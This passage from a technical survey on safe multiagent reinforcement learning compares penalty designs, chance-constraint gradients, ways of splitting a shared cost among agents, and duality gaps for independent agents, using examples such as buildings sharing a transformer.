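In the chance-constraint test, α and δ were both 0.1, so C was allowed to be 0.1 or more for at most 10% of weighted time. The indicator penalty enforced this limit best. With either penalty, the structured critic led to safer policies throughout training.

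Episodes lasted 25 steps, so a 10% allowance permits about 2.5 unsafe steps in every episode. (Discounting makes it 2.2 if they come at the start and 2.8 if they come at the end.)

The CVaR test used the values given earlier, α = 0.2 and a limit of 0.25 for the worst 10%. The agents first learned to head for their landmarks and then to back off. The excess penalty brought the CVaR bound to its target. With plain C as the penalty, the agents became too cautious, giving up reward to keep their risk well below the target.

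This may look odd, since the standard penalty gives the weaker guarantee. A likely explanation is that the two penalties treat steady behavior differently. Agents that always hold C at 0.2 incur no excess penalty with α = 0.2, and their CVaR of 0.2 is within the limit. But they violate the standard penalty's constraint, which requires the average of C to be zero or less. When C varies a lot, the standard penalty is the more lenient one, as with the transformer load that averages 2 kW of slack but is overloaded a fifth of the time. A penalty that doesn't match the safety statement can therefore be too strict or too lenient.

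Part of the extra reward therefore came from a looser rule. With α at 0.2, the agents may stay slightly outside the safe region permanently.

The paper also reports how far the CVaR bound was from the actual CVaR at the end of training.

| Penalty | Ordinary critic | Structured critic |
|---|---|---|
| C | 18.3% | 11.8% |
| $(C-\alpha)_+-\delta$ | 7.6% | 3.7% |

These figures measure how tight the bound was, not how safe the policies were. A single α cannot suit four different trained policies equally well, and Tabas and colleagues note that adjusting α would have improved all four.

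The experiment supports the two changes, but it was small, with two agents, one constraint and very short episodes. It did not simulate buildings or a power network. Tabas and colleagues chose the underlying algorithm because it worked best among several they tried on this task. They did not compare C-MAA2C with other constrained multiagent methods. Each combination was run only five times, so small differences between the curves mean little.

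### Dividing a shared penalty among agents

C-MAA2C gives every agent the same penalty. In the worked transformer example, at λ = 2, building A cut its load by 12 kW and lost 12 units of reward, while building B cut its load by 8 kW and lost 8 units. Tabas and colleagues left open what to do when some agents lose more reward than others to meet a shared limit.

In that example, a common λ at least gives the lowest total loss, 20 units. For both buildings to lose the same amount, 10.1 units each, the weights would have to be about 1.84 for A and 2.25 for B. But this comparison is for buildings that have already learned their best responses. During training, a common penalty also makes learning harder, because an agent gets the same signal whether or not its own action caused the overload.

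SafeDiSTL, Zheng and colleagues' method, addresses the learning problem by dividing the penalty according to influence. It first turns the limit into a cost for the episode's worst violation. Each step adds only the amount by which its violation exceeds the worst so far. Overloads of 10, 5, 25 and 20 kW in successive steps would add costs of 10, 0, 15 and 0, which sum to the peak of 25. After a large overload, smaller ones later in the episode add no cost, so this cost limits neither the number nor the duration of violations.

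The method then divides each step's cost. It differentiates the safety margin of the whole episode with respect to each agent's action, working back through a differentiable simulator, and uses the size of the result as that agent's influence, $z_{i,t}$. With $N$ agents and a cost of $\Delta c_t$, agent $i$ is charged

$$\tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}} .$$

If A has three times B's influence, a cost of 15 becomes 22.5 for A and 7.5 for B. The average cost is still 15.

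The formula assigns shares by influence rather than fault. If each building's action sets its load directly, one more kilowatt from A or B has the same effect on the transformer, so they get equal shares even when A draws 70 kW and B draws 35 kW. The formula also ignores the direction of influence, so an agent that strongly reduced a violation can receive a large charge. Zheng and colleagues list this as a limitation.

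The experiments compared SafeDiSTL with MAPPO-Lagrangian on three tasks, with six training runs each. In the transport task, three agents push a package around obstacles. In navigation, four agents must stay within communication range of one another. In the traffic task, six districts control how many vehicles enter a shared center. "Safe success" means reaching the goal without any violations. The equal-shares column shows results with the same peak cost but without the division, using the better of two ways of updating λ.

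| Task and measure | SafeDiSTL | Equal shares | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle: safe success | 35.6% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Transport, two obstacles: safe success | 16.2% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| Transport, three obstacles: safe success | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Navigation: safe success | 43.9% | 2.6% | 32.8% |
| Traffic: completed trips, relative to unconstrained training | 71.4% | 78.6% | 42.5% |

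Equal shares are a fairer comparison than MAPPO-Lagrangian, which also differs in its cost signal and network design. Dividing the cost clearly helped in transport and navigation. In traffic, agents trained with equal shares completed more trips with similarly few violations, so the advantage over MAPPO-Lagrangian there did not come from dividing the cost.

Safe success requires both avoiding violations and delivering the package. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL avoided violations in only 17.4% of episodes, compared with 21.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The versions with equal shares avoided violations in more than 60% of episodes but almost never delivered the package.

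A different definition of responsibility accounts for whether an action raises or lowers risk. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) studies automated cars merging onto a highway among human drivers. For each possible action, a learned model generates eight possible futures, and the two worst determine the action's risk. A car is responsible only for the risk it adds compared with a safer version of its own policy, so an action that lowers the risk carries no responsibility. Instead of using a multiplier, the method checks each policy update against the cost limits. If the update fails, the method requires larger risk reductions from the more responsible cars.

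In the densest traffic, 31.0% of episodes ended with every car merged and no collision, compared with 18.7% for the best alternative. Teng and colleagues did not test CARGO against SafeDiSTL, and CARGO also changes several other parts of training, so these figures don't show which way of assigning responsibility is better.

*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the question that C-MAA2C left open. Its method, LiRA, keeps one multiplier but learns each agent's share of it, $\rho_i$, so agent $i$ trains with the weight $N\lambda\rho_i$. LiRA aims to maximize the total of the agents' original rewards. To choose the shares, it copies the current training state, runs several short continuations, estimates how the shares affect the total, and discards the copies. In the building test, this took 16 trial updates for every 10 real ones.

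In that test, three buildings shared a cap on grid use. With equal shares, their total comfort score was −16,870. With learned shares, it was −14,510, and the average excess over the cap stayed just within the budget (28.73 kWh against 28.76). In the run Cao and colleagues examined in detail, the larger shares went to two buildings that overcooled their rooms. Cooling less saved electricity and made the occupants more comfortable. A fully trained policy would have stopped overcooling without any penalty, so part of the gain probably came from correcting incomplete learning rather than from better dividing a necessary loss of comfort among the buildings.

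LiRA also had the highest average total reward in the other three tasks, with up to 400 agents. In the largest task, an inventory problem, one of the two costs was about 5% over budget, though lower than with equal shares. Most tasks had only three training runs per method.

The building result was also sensitive to settings. Cao and colleagues tried six variations, changing the number or length of the trial continuations or the step size for the shares. Three variations scored worse than equal shares, and all six exceeded the grid budget on average. Learning the shares thus brings back some of the manual search that an adjustable multiplier was supposed to avoid.

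## Bounding the chance of any violation during an episode

The penalties described so far are computed from one state at a time, and training averages them over steps. This average can't exactly express a limit such as "no overload on at least 95% of days", which concerns each day as a whole. The methods below train on such a limit directly, but the papers they come from all study a single agent.

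### Why per-step costs are not enough

Suppose two buildings overload their transformer from 7 to 8 p.m. on one day in 20. Two other buildings overload theirs on 12 days in 20, each time during a different five-minute step of that hour. In both cases, each of the hour's 12 steps has a 1 in 20 chance of an overload. If the overloads are equally large, any penalty computed from the load has the same average in both cases, with or without discounting. But 5% of days are unsafe in the first case and 60% in the second.

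The union-bound conversion avoids this problem by setting the per-step limit so low that even scattered overloads stay within the allowance. Training on the whole-episode probability itself avoids that extra strictness. As before, $U_t$ is 1 if the state at step $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The product

$$G=\prod_{t=0}^{T}(1-U_t)$$

is 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise. One unsafe step makes it zero, and further unsafe steps change nothing. The average of $G$ is the probability of a safe episode, which must be at least 1 − δ.

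### The gradient of the safety probability

To raise this probability, an algorithm needs its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters θ. The parameters don't appear in $G$, since they affect only how likely each episode is. The probability density of an episode with states $x_t$ and actions $u_t$ is

$$p_\theta=p(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(u_t\mid x_t)\,p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,u_t).$$

Since $\nabla p_\theta=p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta$, the gradient of the average is

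$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G]=\int G\,p_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta=\mathbb{E}\Big[G\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u_t\mid x_t)\Big].$$

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum. Only the policy's terms in that sum depend on θ, so the algorithm doesn't need a model of how the weather or the occupants behave. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) derived this formula in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a longer proof that goes through the episode one step at a time. Mestres and colleagues obtain it as a special case of a 1990 identity that covers any bounded function of an episode.

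Replacing $G$ with the total reward gives the ordinary policy gradient, in which an action needs credit only for the rewards that follow it. With $G$, what happened before the action also matters, because if the transformer was overloaded at noon, the day is unsafe whatever the buildings do in the evening.

The formula also carries over to several agents. The two buildings choose their actions independently, so the logarithm of the joint policy is the sum of the logarithms of their own policies. Building A's gradient is then

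$$\mathbb{E}\Big[G\sum_{t}\nabla_{\theta_A}\log\pi_A(u^A_t\mid x^A_t)\Big].$$

A needs its own observations and actions, plus one bit from the coordinator at the end of each training day indicating whether the day was safe.

Chen and colleagues (2023) add λ times this gradient to the gradient of the reward and update λ after every episode. An unsafe episode raises λ by (1 − δ) times the step size, and a safe one lowers it by δ times the step size. At δ = 5%, one unsafe episode offsets 19 safe ones, so λ stops drifting when one episode in 20 is unsafe.

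### Learning from unsafe episodes

The simplest estimator uses one episode at a time and multiplies $G$ by the sum of the gradient terms. If the transformer is overloaded even once in an episode, $G$ is zero and the episode adds nothing to the safety part of the update, though the reward part still changes the policy. If early policies overload the transformer every day, the safety part stays at zero, and raising λ doesn't help because λ only multiplies it.

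Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from $G$ can reduce the noise with little extra computation. The gradient terms average to zero, so the baseline changes only the noise, not the expected gradient. Mestres and colleagues include such baselines in their general formula. The table shows their effect when 95% of episodes are safe.

| Baseline | Weight of a safe episode | Weight of an unsafe episode | Mean squared weight |
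|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 |

If the gradient terms are about equally large in safe and unsafe episodes, the noise is roughly proportional to the last column, so either baseline reduces the noise about twentyfold. With a baseline of 1, only unsafe episodes contribute to the gradient estimate.

Chen and colleagues use a different remedy, which gives each action its own weight. Let $G_{0:t}$ be 1 if every state up to step $t$ was safe, and let $q(x_t,u_t)$ be the probability that all later states are safe too, given the current state and action. Averaging over what happens after step $t$ gives

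$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[G]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}G_{0:t}\;q(x_t,u_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u_t\mid x_t)\Big].$$

If the first overload comes at 7 p.m., every earlier action now counts and later ones don't. Suppose at 6 p.m. a building either discharges its battery, which leaves a 0.98 probability of staying safe until midnight, or waits, which leaves 0.80. If it chooses each half the time, the average probability is 0.89. With this average as the baseline, discharging gets a weight of +0.09 and waiting gets −0.09, whether or not the transformer is overloaded later that evening.

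A critic has to learn $q$, and its errors bias the gradient. The critic must also take the action into account, because an estimate that depended only on the current state would act as a baseline, and the safety gradient would average to zero. For the two buildings, $q$ depends on both buildings' states and actions, so the critic needs the shared information available during training.

Chen and colleagues prove that the total weight in an episode has lower variance with $q$ than with $G$. They describe the gradient's lower variance only as an intuition, because the proof leaves out the gradient terms.

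Neither remedy works if all the policies near the current one are almost always unsafe. The true gradient is then close to zero, so a better estimate doesn't help. Training has to start from a policy that is sometimes safe, or with a limit that is easier to meet.

### Obstacles, lunar landings and Safety Gym

Chen and colleagues first tested the two gradients on the navigation task with five obstacles. Over 250,000 training episodes, both brought the share of safe episodes to the 95% target, but the version with a critic got there faster and more steadily. Its λ levelled off at about 10, compared with about 20 for the version without a critic. Two unbiased estimates of the same gradient should lead to similar multipliers, so the difference suggests that the critic was biased. The critic used only two adjustable parameters to convert the distance to the nearest obstacle into a probability.

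In the lunar landing task described earlier, which had the same target, 84.3% of landings were safe without any constraint and 89.0% were safe under the cumulative constraint. Under the whole-episode constraint, 93.3% were safe with the simple gradient and 95.3% with the critic version. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, with 200 test landings per run. The critic version also varied least between runs, and its return was close to that of unconstrained training.

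A policy that met a per-step limit set by the union bound would be guaranteed to land safely at least 95% of the time. The 89.0% result therefore means that either the limit in this test was looser or the trained policy didn't meet it. It doesn't rule out reaching the target with a cumulative constraint.

The last test used two tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated navigation problems. The comparison methods build on DDPG, a 2015 algorithm. Chen and colleagues trained ten policies per method and evaluated each five times.

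| Task and method | Return | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, no constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 |
| Point robot, cumulative constraint | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 |
| Point robot, whole-episode constraint | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 |
| Car, no constraint | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| Car, cumulative constraint | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| Car, whole-episode constraint | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

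The whole-episode method has the highest average safety in both tasks, but the scores vary widely. For the car with a cumulative constraint, the average of 89.38 and standard deviation of 29.81 almost exactly match a case where a tenth of the evaluations scored 0% and the rest scored just over 99%. The unconstrained figures fit the same pattern with a fifth of the evaluations at 0%. The car averages therefore seem to differ mainly in how many evaluations failed completely. With ten policies per method, a difference of one failed policy could easily be chance. On the point robot, the two constrained methods earned about the same return, given the spread.

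### Charging only the first violation

Counting only the first violation in each episode, as Cordiano and colleagues do, turns a whole-episode limit into an ordinary limit on an expected cost. The necessary record of whether a violation has already happened is a flag, $f_t$. It starts at 0 and switches to 1 for the rest of the episode after the first unsafe step:

$$f_0=0,\qquad f_{t+1}=\max(f_t,U_t),\qquad c_t=(1-f_t)\,U_t .$$

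The cost $c_t$ is 1 at the first unsafe step and 0 at every other step. If the transformer is overloaded at 7:00, 7:05 and 9:00 p.m., the day contains three unsafe steps, but the total cost is 1. The total is always $1-G$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}c_t\Big]=\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}).$$

The whole-episode chance constraint now requires the expected total of $c_t$ to be at most δ. Schmid and colleagues add the same binary record to the state for systems that can return from an unsafe state to a safe one. An algorithm could assign the cost at the end of the episode, but assigning it at the first violation places it closer to the actions that caused the violation.

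An ordinary actor-critic method with this cost follows the same gradient as Chen and colleagues' critic version. Before any violation, the expected future cost of an action is 1 − $q$, and after a violation it is zero. Because the 1 is only a baseline, lowering this cost gives the same expected update as raising $q$. A designer can use existing software, such as C-MAA2C with $c_t$ as the penalty, and update λ with the episode's total cost minus δ.

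The sum must be undiscounted. At γ = 0.99, a first overload at 7 p.m. in a day that starts at midnight would count for only 0.10, so a 5% limit on the discounted sum would allow such overloads on about 49% of days.

The flag has two drawbacks. First, it doesn't deter violations after the first one. After an overload at 7:00 p.m., further overloads that evening carry no penalty, so both buildings earn more by going back to their preferred 120 kW. Second, a policy may choose actions that are certain to be unsafe. Schmid and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two actions. The first has a cost of 0 and is always unsafe, and the second has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If at least 25% of runs must be safe, the policy with the lowest expected cost picks each action in half of its runs. When only the cost of safe runs counts, always choosing the second action is as good as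 any other policy, and 50% of runs are safe.

For the transformer, a simpler fix is to keep a second penalty on the size of overloads, with its own multiplier, that still applies after the first violation. Ending the training episode at the first violation would be a poor substitute because the buildings could learn to overload the transformer on purpose. Their rewards are mostly negative, since they consist of electricity costs and discomfort, so an early end would spare them the rest of the day's losses.

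The second drawback is that agents acting alone may not see the flag. The coordinator can compute it during training and give it to the critics, but in operation building A's agent doesn't know B's load, so it can't tell whether the transformer has been overloaded. The equation above still holds for policies that ignore the flag, but those policies can't behave differently after a violation. In this example, behaving differently would mostly mean that the agents stop trying to avoid overloads for the rest of the day. They can still stop trying on days they recognize. If overloads are hard to avoid on the coldest days, both agents can learn, without communicating, to use the whole 5% allowance on those days.

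### Certificates that track the remaining budget

The flag has only two values, so limiting the total harm in an episode requires tracking the remaining budget in the state. Lu and Yi use the remaining budget to calculate, before running a policy, an upper bound on the probability that its discounted total cost exceeds a budget $d$. They call this bound a Bellman distributional certificate.

Let $v_t(x,b)$ be the probability that the budget runs out if the system is in state $x$ at step $t$ with $b$ left. If the policy takes action $u$, which has cost $c(x,u)$, then

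$$v_t(x,b)=\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,u)\;v_{t+1}\big(x',\,b-\gamma^t c(x,u)\big).$$

At the last step, $v$ is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. The algorithm works backward from there to the first step. It rounds costs up and the initial budget down, so rounding can only overstate the risk.

The transition probabilities are unknown, so the algorithm samples the next state many times for each state-action pair. It then uses the worst probabilities consistent with the samples. Suppose an action leads to either a mild evening with a 1% risk of running out or a cold one with a 20% risk. If cold evenings made up 10% of the samples, the estimated risk is 2.9%. If the samples are consistent with a cold-evening probability as high as 14%, the certificate uses 3.7%. The same samples can be used for every policy, so comparing many policies requires no extra data.

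Lu and Yi prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the method needs

$$n\left(\frac{h^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{h}{\rho^2}\right)$$

samples, where $n$ is the number of pairs of state and action and $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. With high probability, the resulting policy then meets the chance constraint. Its return is within ε, plus any error of the planner, of the best candidate policy whose risk is at least ρ below the limit. They also prove that no method can need substantially fewer samples in the worst case.

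The assumptions are strong. The sets of states and actions must be finite, and a simulator must be able to start from any state. Each action may lead to only a few possible next states, and the designer must know an upper limit on that number. The theorem also assumes a planner that finds a nearly best policy among those that pass. Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy under such a constraint is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

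They tested the method on a battery in the IEEE 14-bus network, a small standard model of a power grid. The model has 176 states and five actions, and the algorithm chose among 145 candidate policies. The safety constraint allowed the discounted severity of line overloads to exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of runs. The comparison method limited the expected discounted severity to 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, which by Markov's inequality is enough to satisfy the same constraint.

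| Samples per state and action | Certificates | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No policy passed | No policy passed |
| 1,500 | A policy in 59 of 60 trials | No policy passed |
| 5,000 | The best policy in all 60 trials, return 4.464 | No policy passed |
| 20,000 | A policy in all 60 trials | Average return 4.453 |
| 1,000,000 | Not tested | Average return 4.455 |

The main benefit was needing less data for the certificates. Even with perfect knowledge of the system, limiting expected cost would have reduced the return by only about 0.2%. Lu and Yi also offer a version that learns from whole episodes and needs no model. On a toy problem with eight decision states, training took 168 million episodes. The selected policy had a 12.6% risk, within the 13% limit, and its return was 2.5% below that of the best deterministic policy.

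As they stand, the certificates can't enforce a budget of zero, because the method reserves part of the budget for costs beyond its planning horizon. Fixed-length episodes need no reserve, and the remaining budget then serves the same purpose as the flag.

With several agents, the main problem is the amount of data needed. One battery has 176 × 5 = 880 state-action pairs. Two such batteries, treated as one system, have 880², or about 774,000. Taking 5,000 samples of each pair would require nearly 4 billion in total.

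### Keeping to the limit during training

The policies may break the limit while λ is still adjusting, which hardly matters in a simulator but does on real equipment. Mestres and colleagues address this with robust safe gradient flow, which limits each change to the policy instead of weighting a penalty.

Let $g(\theta)$ be the amount by which a policy exceeds the limit, for example the share of unsafe days minus 5%. The method looks for the change ξ that is closest to the one that would raise the reward fastest, provided that

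$$k_1\,g(\theta)+\nabla g(\theta)^{\top}\xi+\frac{k_2}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le 0 ,$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are positive settings. It then moves the parameters by a fraction of ξ.

Suppose a single parameter controls how heavily the buildings load the transformer, and raising it by 1 adds about 10 percentage points to the share of unsafe days. Let $k_1=1$ and $k_2=0.1$. If 3% of days are unsafe, the rule allows ξ up to 0.18. At 5%, ξ can't be positive. At 6%, ξ must be −0.11 or lower, so the parameter has to decrease even if the reward falls.

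The guarantee allows for estimation errors. If the first policy meets the limit, then with high probability no policy over a chosen number of updates exceeds it by more than a margin. If the first policy breaks the limit, the excess shrinks with each update until only the margin is left. Running more episodes per update reduces the part of the margin due to sampling, but not the part due to biased estimates. A designer who knows the margin can tighten the limit by that amount. The guarantee limits each policy's chance of a violation, so at a limit of 5%, one training episode in 20 may still be unsafe.

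The theory covers the whole-episode constraint, but Mestres and colleagues found that training on the product of indicators tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse. They therefore used the smoothed per-step cost, with the union-bound allowance and γ = 0.99. Humanoid episodes lasted 500 steps and drone episodes lasted 1,000. At those lengths, their formula gives an upper bound above 100% on the share of unsafe episodes, so it provides no guarantee.

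They acknowledge that the experiments also used fewer episodes than the theorem requires and larger steps than the theory allows. The theorem requires about 460 million episodes per update for a network with 100,000 parameters, gradient entries no larger than 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence over 1,000 updates. The drone's training used 8,192 simulated drones per update, each flying for about a quarter of a second.

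The robots nevertheless did well in simulation. Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets while avoiding obstacles. In all four tasks, their method produced far fewer episodes with a violation than plain PPO did. On squatting, it was safer than PPO with a multiplier and earned about the same reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did equally well with the right penalty weight, but that weight differed from task to task. The trained policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone dodged two obstacles that moved toward it. These hardware trials were demonstrations and did not measure how often violations occur.

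The update could work for several agents that train together. The coordinator would combine a few sums over all the agents' gradients into shared numbers, which each agent could use to compute its own part of ξ. The safety guarantee depends only on the constraint, so it would hold even if the buildings had different rewards. However, it requires more episodes as the total number of parameters grows, so each additional agent makes it harder to obtain.

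## When the multiplier method misses its target

Even with the right penalty and good gradient estimates, training can end with a joint policy that violates the safety limit. Many convergence proofs cover the average over all training rounds, and the last round can be far from that average. With several agents, there may also be no multiplier value at which training produces the best policy they can follow independently.

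### Guarantees for the average round

Chen and colleagues, who train directly on the probability of a safe episode, analyze an idealized version of their algorithm. After each multiplier update, it finds a policy whose penalized return is within ε of the best possible at the current λ. Over many rounds, the probability of a safe episode then averages at least 1 − δ, and the return averages at least

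$$R^\ast-\frac{\eta_\lambda(1-\delta)^2}{2}-\varepsilon ,$$

where $R^\ast$ is again the best return of any policy that meets the limit.

A small step size tightens this bound but slows the search for λ. After $k$ rounds, the bound on the search error includes the term $(\lambda^\ast-\lambda_0)^2/(2\eta_\lambda k)$, where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value and $\lambda^\ast$ the best one. If $\lambda^\ast$ is 300 and training starts from zero with a step size of 1, this term takes 45,000 rounds to fall to one unit of return. With a step size of 10, it takes 4,500 rounds, but the permanent loss for δ = 5% rises from 0.45 to 4.5 units. Chen and colleagues took only one gradient step per round in their experiments, so the theorems don't cover the policies they tested.

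A good average across rounds doesn't ensure a good final policy, as with the load that swung between 120 kW and 80 kW. If 95 rounds in every 100 produce a policy that is always safe and the other five produce one that overloads the transformer daily, a designer who installs the last policy has a 1 in 20 chance of daily overloads. Picking a saved policy at random and keeping it carries the same risk. Picking a new one every morning limits overloads to 5% of days, but both buildings have to pick policies from the same round.

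### A game with two choices

A game small enough to solve by hand shows how rounds can differ this much. Two agents each choose A or B once, without seeing the other's choice. The team earns a reward of 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. It violates the constraint unless both choose B. The allowed probability of a violation is 50%.

| How the agents choose | Average reward | Probability of a violation |
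|---|---|---|
| Both always A | 1 | 100% |
| Both always B | 0 | 0% |
| One shared coin: both A or both B | 0.5 | 50% |
| A separate fair coin for each | 0.25 | 75% |
| Each chooses A with probability 29.3% | 0.086 | 50% |

The last row shows the best result that independent agents can achieve. If each chooses A with probability $p$, both choose B with probability $(1-p)^2$. This must be at least 0.5, so $p$ can be at most $1-\sqrt{0.5}$, or 29.3%. The reward is $p^2$, and unequal probabilities give a lower reward. Agents that share a coin earn almost six times as much at the same risk.

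The multiplier method finds neither of these policies. After the penalty, the team gets $1-0.5\lambda$ if both agents choose A, $0.5\lambda$ if both choose B and $-0.5\lambda$ if they differ. It is therefore best for both to choose A while λ is below 1 and B when λ is above 1. With a step size of 0.3 and a start at zero, seven rounds of A raise λ to 1.05. A round of B then lowers it to 0.90, a round of A raises it back to 1.05, and the two alternate forever. Each individual policy either always violates the constraint or never earns anything, even though the average over rounds eventually looks ideal, with a reward of 0.5 and a violation half the time.

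In the transformer example, where loads respond smoothly to λ, a small enough step size makes the swings die out. In this example, a small step size only makes λ swing less, and the agents still jump between the two extremes. If the allowed probability is 5% instead of 50%, both agents choose A in about one round in 20, and violate the constraint every time they do. Agents that share a coin can then earn 0.05, while independent agents can earn at most 0.0006.

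Why does the 29.3% policy never appear? If the agents choose A with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, their penalized reward is

$$p_1p_2+\lambda(1-p_1)(1-p_2)-0.5\lambda .$$

The penalized reward is linear in each agent's own probability, so at any fixed λ, mixing A and B is never better than the best pure choice. At λ ≈ 0.41, if only one agent moves away from 29.3%, it gains nothing. But if both raise their probability slightly, the penalized reward goes up, so training drifts away from the policy.

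Agents that learn in parallel can also get stuck. Suppose both choose A 95% of the time. For either agent, choosing A earns 0.95 on average, while choosing B avoids a violation only in the 5% of cases where the other agent also chooses B. B is therefore better only when $0.05\lambda$ exceeds 0.95, or λ is above 19. If λ is capped below 19, the violations can become permanent. Once both agents choose B 95% of the time, λ must fall below about 0.05 before A becomes the better choice again for either.

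### Why independent agents have a duality gap

Let $R(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a joint policy and $G(\pi)$ the amount by which it exceeds the limit, negative if there is slack. The duality gap is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\,\max_{\pi}\big[R(\pi)-\lambda G(\pi)\big]\;-\;\max_{\pi:\,G(\pi)\le0}R(\pi).$$

The first part is the multiplier method's target value, and the second is the best value any allowed policy reaches within the constraint. In the game above, these are 0.5 (at λ = 1) and 0.086, so the gap is 0.414.

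Altman and later Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for one agent with expected constraints. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) shows why this fails for a team. In its occupation measure, $\nu(x,a,b)$ is the share of weighted time the team spends in state $x$ taking actions $a$ and $b$. Rewards and constraints are weighted sums of these shares. For a single agent, the set of possible shares is convex, meaning that the average of two policies' shares always belongs to some third policy. A single randomized policy can therefore achieve whatever switching between two policies achieves on average.

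Independent agents have to satisfy an additional condition in every state:

$$\nu(x,a,b)\,\nu(x)=\nu(x,a)\,\nu(x,b),$$

where $\nu(x)$, $\nu(x,a)$ and $\nu(x,b)$ are the totals for the state and for each agent's action in it. In the game, "both A" and "both B" each satisfy this condition, but an even mixture of them does not. The mixture gives "both A" a share of 0.5, while each agent chooses A half the time, and 0.5 × 0.5 is only 0.25. The set is no longer convex, and Chen, Huang and Zhou know of no efficient general algorithm for the resulting problem.

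Their argument also gives the size of the gap. At a fixed λ, the team faces an unconstrained problem, which always has an optimal joint policy that doesn't randomize. Agents can follow such a policy independently, so at every λ they do as well as a team with a shared coin, and the first part of the gap is the same for both. A team with a shared coin is in effect one agent, so its gap is zero. The gap for independent agents is therefore exactly what they lose by not having a shared coin.

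The argument assumes that every agent sees the whole state, but the two buildings don't. For them, the method's target is the best value they could reach by using a shared coin flip before each episode to choose a pair of policies. The gap is again the amount by which the shared coin would improve on the best value they can reach without it.

In Chen, Huang and Zhou's example, two agents earn 1 whenever their actions match, but they must choose action 0 together at least 1/16 of the time, and likewise action 1. Under these requirements, a coordinated team can earn 1 at every step, while independent agents can average at most 0.625. In the simulation, the multiplier method alternated between "always 0" and "always 1", each of which breaks one of the two requirements.

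*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) had already described another two-agent game in which the multiplier method misses its target. The agents earn 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2, and 2 otherwise. Both choosing action 2 has a cost of 1, and the average cost may not exceed 0.5. The method's target is 3.5, but agents that choose independently can reach at most about 3.09 within the limit. At the best multiplier, both choosing action 1 and both choosing action 2 are equally good after the penalty, but always choosing action 2 breaks the limit.

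Whole-episode limits can have a gap even with one agent, because the probability of a safe episode isn't a weighted sum of time shares. Chen and colleagues prove that this gap is at most $\lambda\,\delta\,T/(T+1)$, the same expression that bounds the reward lost under the stricter per-step limit. Their proof relies on a related per-step problem having no gap, so it doesn't carry over to independent agents. If the state includes the flag that records the first violation, the limit becomes an ordinary expected total. A single agent then has no gap if its policy can also depend on the time step.

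Many shared constraints cause no gap. In the transformer example, comfort falls off smoothly and the best loads are a fixed 58 kW and 42 kW, so a coin flip would not improve the result. Gaps are more likely when agents have several good plans that work only if everyone follows the same one.

### Proofs that assume there is no gap

A zero gap is called strong duality, and some multiagent convergence proofs depend on it. Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, try to establish it for potential games, where one common function tracks what any agent gains by changing its own policy. Teams with a shared reward are a special case. Feng et al. require that each agent can restore safety by itself, with some margin, whatever the others do, and they give an algorithm for checking this condition.

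The condition does not rule out a gap. Alatur and colleagues' game satisfies it, because either agent can avoid the cost by choosing action 1, but still has a gap of about 0.41. The error is in the appendix, where the proof treats the set of time shares as convex, which is false for independent policies.

Chen, Huang and Zhou allow for the gap, but their convergence theorem for the multiplier method is still too strong. It bounds the expected excess over the limit in a randomly drawn round, counting safe rounds as zero. In the A/B game, this bound approaches 0.146 as training gets longer, but the actual expected excess is 0.25, because half the rounds exceed the limit by 0.5. The proof compares λ with a reference value that changes from round to round. Adding up the rounds requires a fixed value, and with one, the argument covers only an average in which safe rounds offset unsafe ones. Feng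 and colleagues use the same step. They also return a policy drawn from the training rounds, with more weight on later rounds. The weighting reduces the effect of early mistakes, but in the A/B game the returned policy is still one of the two extremes.

Some more recent work doesn't need strong duality. Shmueli and Shperberg's fixed-point guarantee relies only on the multiplier update, so a duality gap doesn't invalidate it. But the guarantee doesn't apply to the A/B game if the agents always respond as well as possible, because λ then never settles. In *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace the exact problem with an easier one and claim an exact equilibrium only where the two problems coincide. A designer who reads that independent agents converge should check for a similar restriction.

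### Agents with different interests

C-MAA2C gives each agent its own reward, so usually no joint policy is best for all of them. Proofs for this setting instead aim for a Nash equilibrium, which is a joint policy within the limit that no agent can improve for itself by changing only its own policy while staying within the limit. An equilibrium can still be poor. In the A/B game, for example, both agents always choosing B is an equilibrium that earns nothing.

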